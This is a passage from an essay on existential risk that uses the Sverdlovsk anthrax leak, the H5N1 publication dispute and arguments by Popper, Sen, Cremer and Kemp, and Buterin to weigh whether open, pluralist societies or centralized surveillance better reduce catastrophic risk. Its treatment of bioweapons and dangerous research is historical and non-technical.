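The facility belonged to a secret biological weapons programme. The United States ended its own offensive programme in November 1969, and *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that the Soviet government decided to set up a large one at about the same time. The Soviet government continued the programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. The leak happened because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

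The truth about the leak came out slowly. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first rumours in October 1979. The Soviet news agency Tass called the accusations lies, and the city stayed closed to foreigners. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local Communist Party chief in 1979, told President George Bush privately in February 1992 that the military was responsible, and said so publicly that May. By his account, the head of the KGB had asked for the production facilities to be scrapped after the accident, but the military moved the work to another region. A Russian general was still denying the accident in 1998.

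Internal papers show that Soviet officials kept the secret through the reforms of the late 1980s. In December 1989, they decided to keep blaming natural causes. The following month, the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that the accident was under investigation. The defence minister objected that this would contradict all the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, concludes from a memo to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, that officials lied to each other and even to him. In August 1990, Gorbachev's foreign minister told the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons."

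The danger thus came from a state with one of the world's strongest police systems. Its surveillance could detect dissidents but did not stop the military from breaking a treaty, and citizens who suspected the truth could not safely investigate. The same problem could arise with the Panopticon, whose freedom tags would record ordinary people, because the people who ran the system would also decide what to do with dangerous laboratories. Structured transparency would help only if outsiders could inspect those laboratories too.

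In the earlier example of an engineered pandemic, the Panopticon removed 4.8 percentage points of existential risk and added 1 point through the danger of tyranny. Suppose its rulers also kept a secret weapons programme. If the programme had a one in 2,600 chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe, it would add 3.8 points over a century and cancel the remaining gain.

The Soviet secret came out largely because there were other countries. Émigrés had somewhere to publish, American satellites photographed roadblocks, and a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British ambassadors then confronted the Kremlin together. Under a singleton, Pasechnik would have had nowhere to go, and there would have been no foreign government to protest. This seems the best argument from Sverdlovsk for pluralism, meaning a world with many independent centres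 of power.

However, rivalry between countries also helps explain why the programme existed. A world government would have no foreign enemies to arm against, although it might want weapons against rebels. We can't tell from Sverdlovsk which effect is larger.

One accident doesn't prove a rule about closed societies. Anthrax isn't contagious, so the leak could never have threatened humanity's survival. Open societies also have dangerous laboratories, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Outsiders made mistakes about Sverdlovsk too. Meselson, a Harvard biologist, told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. American intelligence analysts had long rejected that explanation, but the US government's other main accusation, that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow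 rain" in Southeast Asia, turned out to be unsubstantiated. Unlike the Soviet officials, Meselson could keep asking to visit the city, then collect new evidence and publish a conclusion opposite to his earlier one.

### Correcting mistakes

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument for institutions that allow this. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he proposed that we stop asking who should rule and ask how to keep bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed, whether or not voters are wise. He also favoured small reforms, because people can see when a small change goes wrong and reverse it.

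The physicist David Deutsch extended this to knowledge in general in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks problems are inevitable but soluble, and that societies solve them by guessing at solutions and criticizing the guesses. No precaution can protect us from a danger that nobody has foreseen, so he thinks the best protection is the ability to create knowledge quickly when a danger appears. On this view, a regime that suppresses criticism to keep everyone safe gives up its main defence against such dangers.

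The best-known evidence comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and governments that face elections have reason to respond. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed about 30 million people, by the estimate Sen used. During the famine, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

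Sen's other findings are less favorable to democracy. In 1989, he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference killed more people every eight years than China's famine had. A free press is good at exposing sudden disasters but much worse at making governments act on slow or invisible harms. An extinction risk that hasn't yet hurt anyone is closer to the second kind.

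The main difficulty in applying these arguments to maxipok is that Popper, Deutsch and Sen describe how people learn from mistakes, and no one would survive extinction to learn from it. Openness can therefore reduce extinction risk only if smaller accidents come first.

Suppose a kind of research causes 100 small accidents for every one that would end civilization. An open society notices the first accident and makes the research safe, while a closed one covers up the accidents and acts only after the twentieth.

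| Society | When it makes the research safe | Chance that civilization ends first |
|---|---|---|
| Open | After the first small accident | 1% |
| Closed | After the twentieth | 18% |

If the research produces no warnings, open and closed societies are equally exposed, and whichever regulates it in advance is safer. The Sverdlovsk leak was a warning, but the Soviet military either ignored it or responded only by moving the work elsewhere.

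### Whether voters would prevent a catastrophe

Democracies may be poor at acting early against existential risks. Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that most voters know little about politics because learning more takes time and hardly changes any result. Many also hold irrational beliefs, since casting one mistaken vote does them almost no harm, while disagreeing with friends might. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer benefits that voters can see soon, and leave the burdens to people who can't yet vote. Most existential risks are complicated, unlikely in any given year, or far off, so these pressures tend to make voters and politicians neglect them.

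Porter and Gibbons don't claim that any other system would do better. They say nobody knows which system minimizes existential risk, because we can't wait for catastrophes and compare the results. They recommend "political experimentalism," which would allow some undemocratic systems as experiments, and use it to dispute John Rawls's claim that justice requires an equal right to vote.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that democracy must be safest. But an experiment is useful only if people can see that it is failing and stop it, which is close to what Popper asked for. An undemocratic system that controlled the press and couldn't be removed would be a bad experiment even if it began with excellent policies. The objections of Porter and Gibbons also count mainly against voters deciding technical questions. They give much less reason to do without independent courts, journalists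 or scientists, whose absence protected the Soviet programme.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp defend democratic control more directly in *Democratising Risk*. They warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do harm. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to claim new powers in an emergency and keep them. They cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and a study that found natural disasters killed more people where executives used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's size. The study's finding is suggestive, but governments might also use more powers when a disaster is worse in ways the study didn't measure.

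Cremer and Kemp's most relevant example is nuclear weapons. The United States responded to the threat of nuclear war by giving the president sole power to launch and by building a huge system of military secrecy. They think this made the country less democratic but not necessarily safer. So a country that is open in most respects can still be secretive about the things most likely to destroy it.

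Cremer and Kemp argue for public deliberation partly because experts have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. Their case doesn't depend on the public having better technical judgement than experts. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examined physicists' assurances about a particle collider, similarly argued in 2000 that the managers of such experiments choose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists apply their own standards of acceptable risk, which may not match other people's.

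It is less clear whether deliberation would make humanity safer. A representative assembly might reject the Panopticon, or demand it after a bad attack, as Bostrom expects a frightened public to do. It might also refuse to fund protection against something that had never happened. Even in open societies, critics can suffer for speaking out. In a forum post about *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over matters including whether the paper should be published and whether it would cost them funding.

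### The bird flu papers

The opposite danger is that an open society will publish something it should have kept secret. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu, which rarely spreads between people, might come to spread more easily among mammals. The US government had helped fund both projects. In December, its biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

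Leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments in January 2012, and it lasted about a year. In February, a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed the results to judge which natural viruses were dangerous, and that leaving out details would be impractical and do little to stop a determined group. In March, the board changed its mind after reviewing revised papers, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing. Both papers were published by the end of June.

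In some ways, this is a good example of open correction. Scientists and officials argued in public, a board reconsidered, and researchers paused voluntarily. But the argument began only after the teams had finished the experiments, and the board could only advise. The American government later paused funding for some research of this type in 2014, resumed it under a new review process in 2017, and suspended funding for dangerous work again in May 2025.

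Popper's own reasoning gives some support to secrecy here, because the board could have corrected a mistaken decision to withhold the details by releasing them a year later, whereas nobody could have taken them back once they were out. A person who values the ability to correct mistakes should therefore accept some delay before publishing dangerous results, provided somebody independent can end it, as nobody could with Soviet secrecy about Sverdlovsk.

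Partial secrecy may also fail. Nielsen describes how Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, told a writer that there was a simple way to make a crude bomb but refused to describe it. A physicist read the interview and worked out the design. For some inventions, knowing that they are possible may be most of what another expert needs.

Nielsen also imagines a planet where nobody has ever seen fire because the air smothers it, but whose sands could burn out of control if someone supplied a spark and a little oxygen. Its people would be safe only because they didn't understand chemistry. Deutsch is right that knowledge is usually the best defence, but an open scientific community there would probably discover how to destroy everything before learning how to prevent it. We can't be sure that Earth has no similar danger.

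Having many independent decision-makers makes such a release more likely. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this "the unilateralist's curse." Suppose 20 laboratories could each publish a dangerous result, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is about 64%.

Pluralism is a great advantage when a single success is enough. If 20 countries each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a hidden danger, the chance that at least one notices is 99.9%, but a world government with the same ability would miss it 70% of the time. Independence therefore helps people find and expose dangers, but makes it harder to keep them from being released. An ideal arrangement might let many people criticize and look for dangers while a few accountable bodies could veto irreversible releases, though it would be hard to stop the vetoes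 from growing into censorship.

### Defence without central control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a way to reduce these dangers without concentrating power. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) called it "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Like Bostrom's differential technological development, it would speed up protective technologies. Buterin also favors those that people can use without depending on a powerful authority, such as air filters, quick vaccines, secure software, and tools that help readers judge whether a claim is true.

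He thinks free societies do better where defence is easier than attack. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped small communities govern themselves. Cheap protection against pandemics might similarly remove much of the reason for the Panopticon.

Buterin has since accepted that defensive technology may not be enough on its own. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he wrote that people have to slow dangerous developments as well as speed up good ones. He suggested making AI users, companies and developers liable for harm. If liability wasn't enough, the world could prepare a way to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new approval every week. Each approval would have to cover every country's chips, which would make the power harder to abuse. This is still central control, though much narrower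 than a world government.

A more basic problem is who will pay. Suppose a filter costs a café owner $1,000, improves her own health by $300, and protects her customers by $2,000. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but she would be $700 worse off if she bought it. Nielsen points out that markets undersupply safety for this reason, and that both Buterin and Bostrom leave open how to make protective technology profitable. He suggests considering a tax on the dangers that AI companies create, similar to a carbon tax. He wants to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions, but he has come to doubt that open, aggressive basic science should continue forever. A danger tax would need a government able to measure the danger and collect the money, and it would work badly if companies could move to a country without one.

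| Threat | How decentralized defence could help | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Clean air, early detection and rapid vaccines slow the spread | The pathogen may infect most people before anyone notices it |
| Secret state weapons programme | Foreign scientists, journalists and defectors may expose it | The state can design weapons to defeat published defences |
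| Nuclear war | Shelters and stored food help people survive | Attackers can still destroy cities |
| Hostile superintelligence | Secure software and rival AI systems make a takeover harder | It may find weaknesses faster than people can repair them |
| Experiment with a hidden danger | Open criticism may reveal the problem beforehand | If nobody foresees it, there is nothing to defend against |

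Buterin's programme is a good reason to doubt that humanity must choose between the Panopticon and catastrophe. But like the Panopticon, it is least reassuring about threats for which a single failure would be catastrophic.

### What would count as evidence

The best test would compare how open and closed countries handle similar dangers, especially how often accidents happen, how long governments take to admit them, and whether they fix the cause. Researchers would also have to allow for wealth, because rich countries have better hospitals and are more often democratic.

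Existing studies cover smaller disasters. Matthew Kahn compared deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found that democracies and countries with better institutions lost fewer people. The evidence from Covid-19 is more mixed. Yusuke Narita and Ayumi Sudo argued in 2021 that democracy itself caused more deaths and slower growth during 2020. In a 2022 comparison of 177 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found that infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another, while pandemic preparedness scores had little relation to them. If trust does reduce infections, secrecy could be dangerous even when it succeeds in the short run, because people who discover they have been deceived are less likely to cooperate in the next emergency. Porter and Gibbons add that democracies' generally better record may not be due to their democratic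 institutions.

Secrecy in closed countries also makes accident data unreliable. A researcher who compared laboratory accidents in 1985 using official records would have counted Sverdlovsk as an outbreak of food poisoning. If closed countries had twice as many accidents as open ones and hid half of them, the two would look equally safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes two historians of the Soviet programme who say that its most important facilities are still closed to outsiders and that Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about it. Russia says it has no such weapons today, but NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that Western officials have doubts about its compliance with the treaty.

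Extreme disasters are also too rare for simple comparisons between open and closed societies. If there were equal numbers of each and closed ones had disasters at twice the rate, researchers would need about 70 disasters to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They can learn more from smaller events and near misses, such as laboratory infections, false nuclear alarms and delays in reporting outbreaks. A country that became more open or more closed without becoming much richer or poorer would be especially informative. For such comparisons, independent investigators would need access to laboratories in every country, which the biological weapons treaty still doesn't give them.
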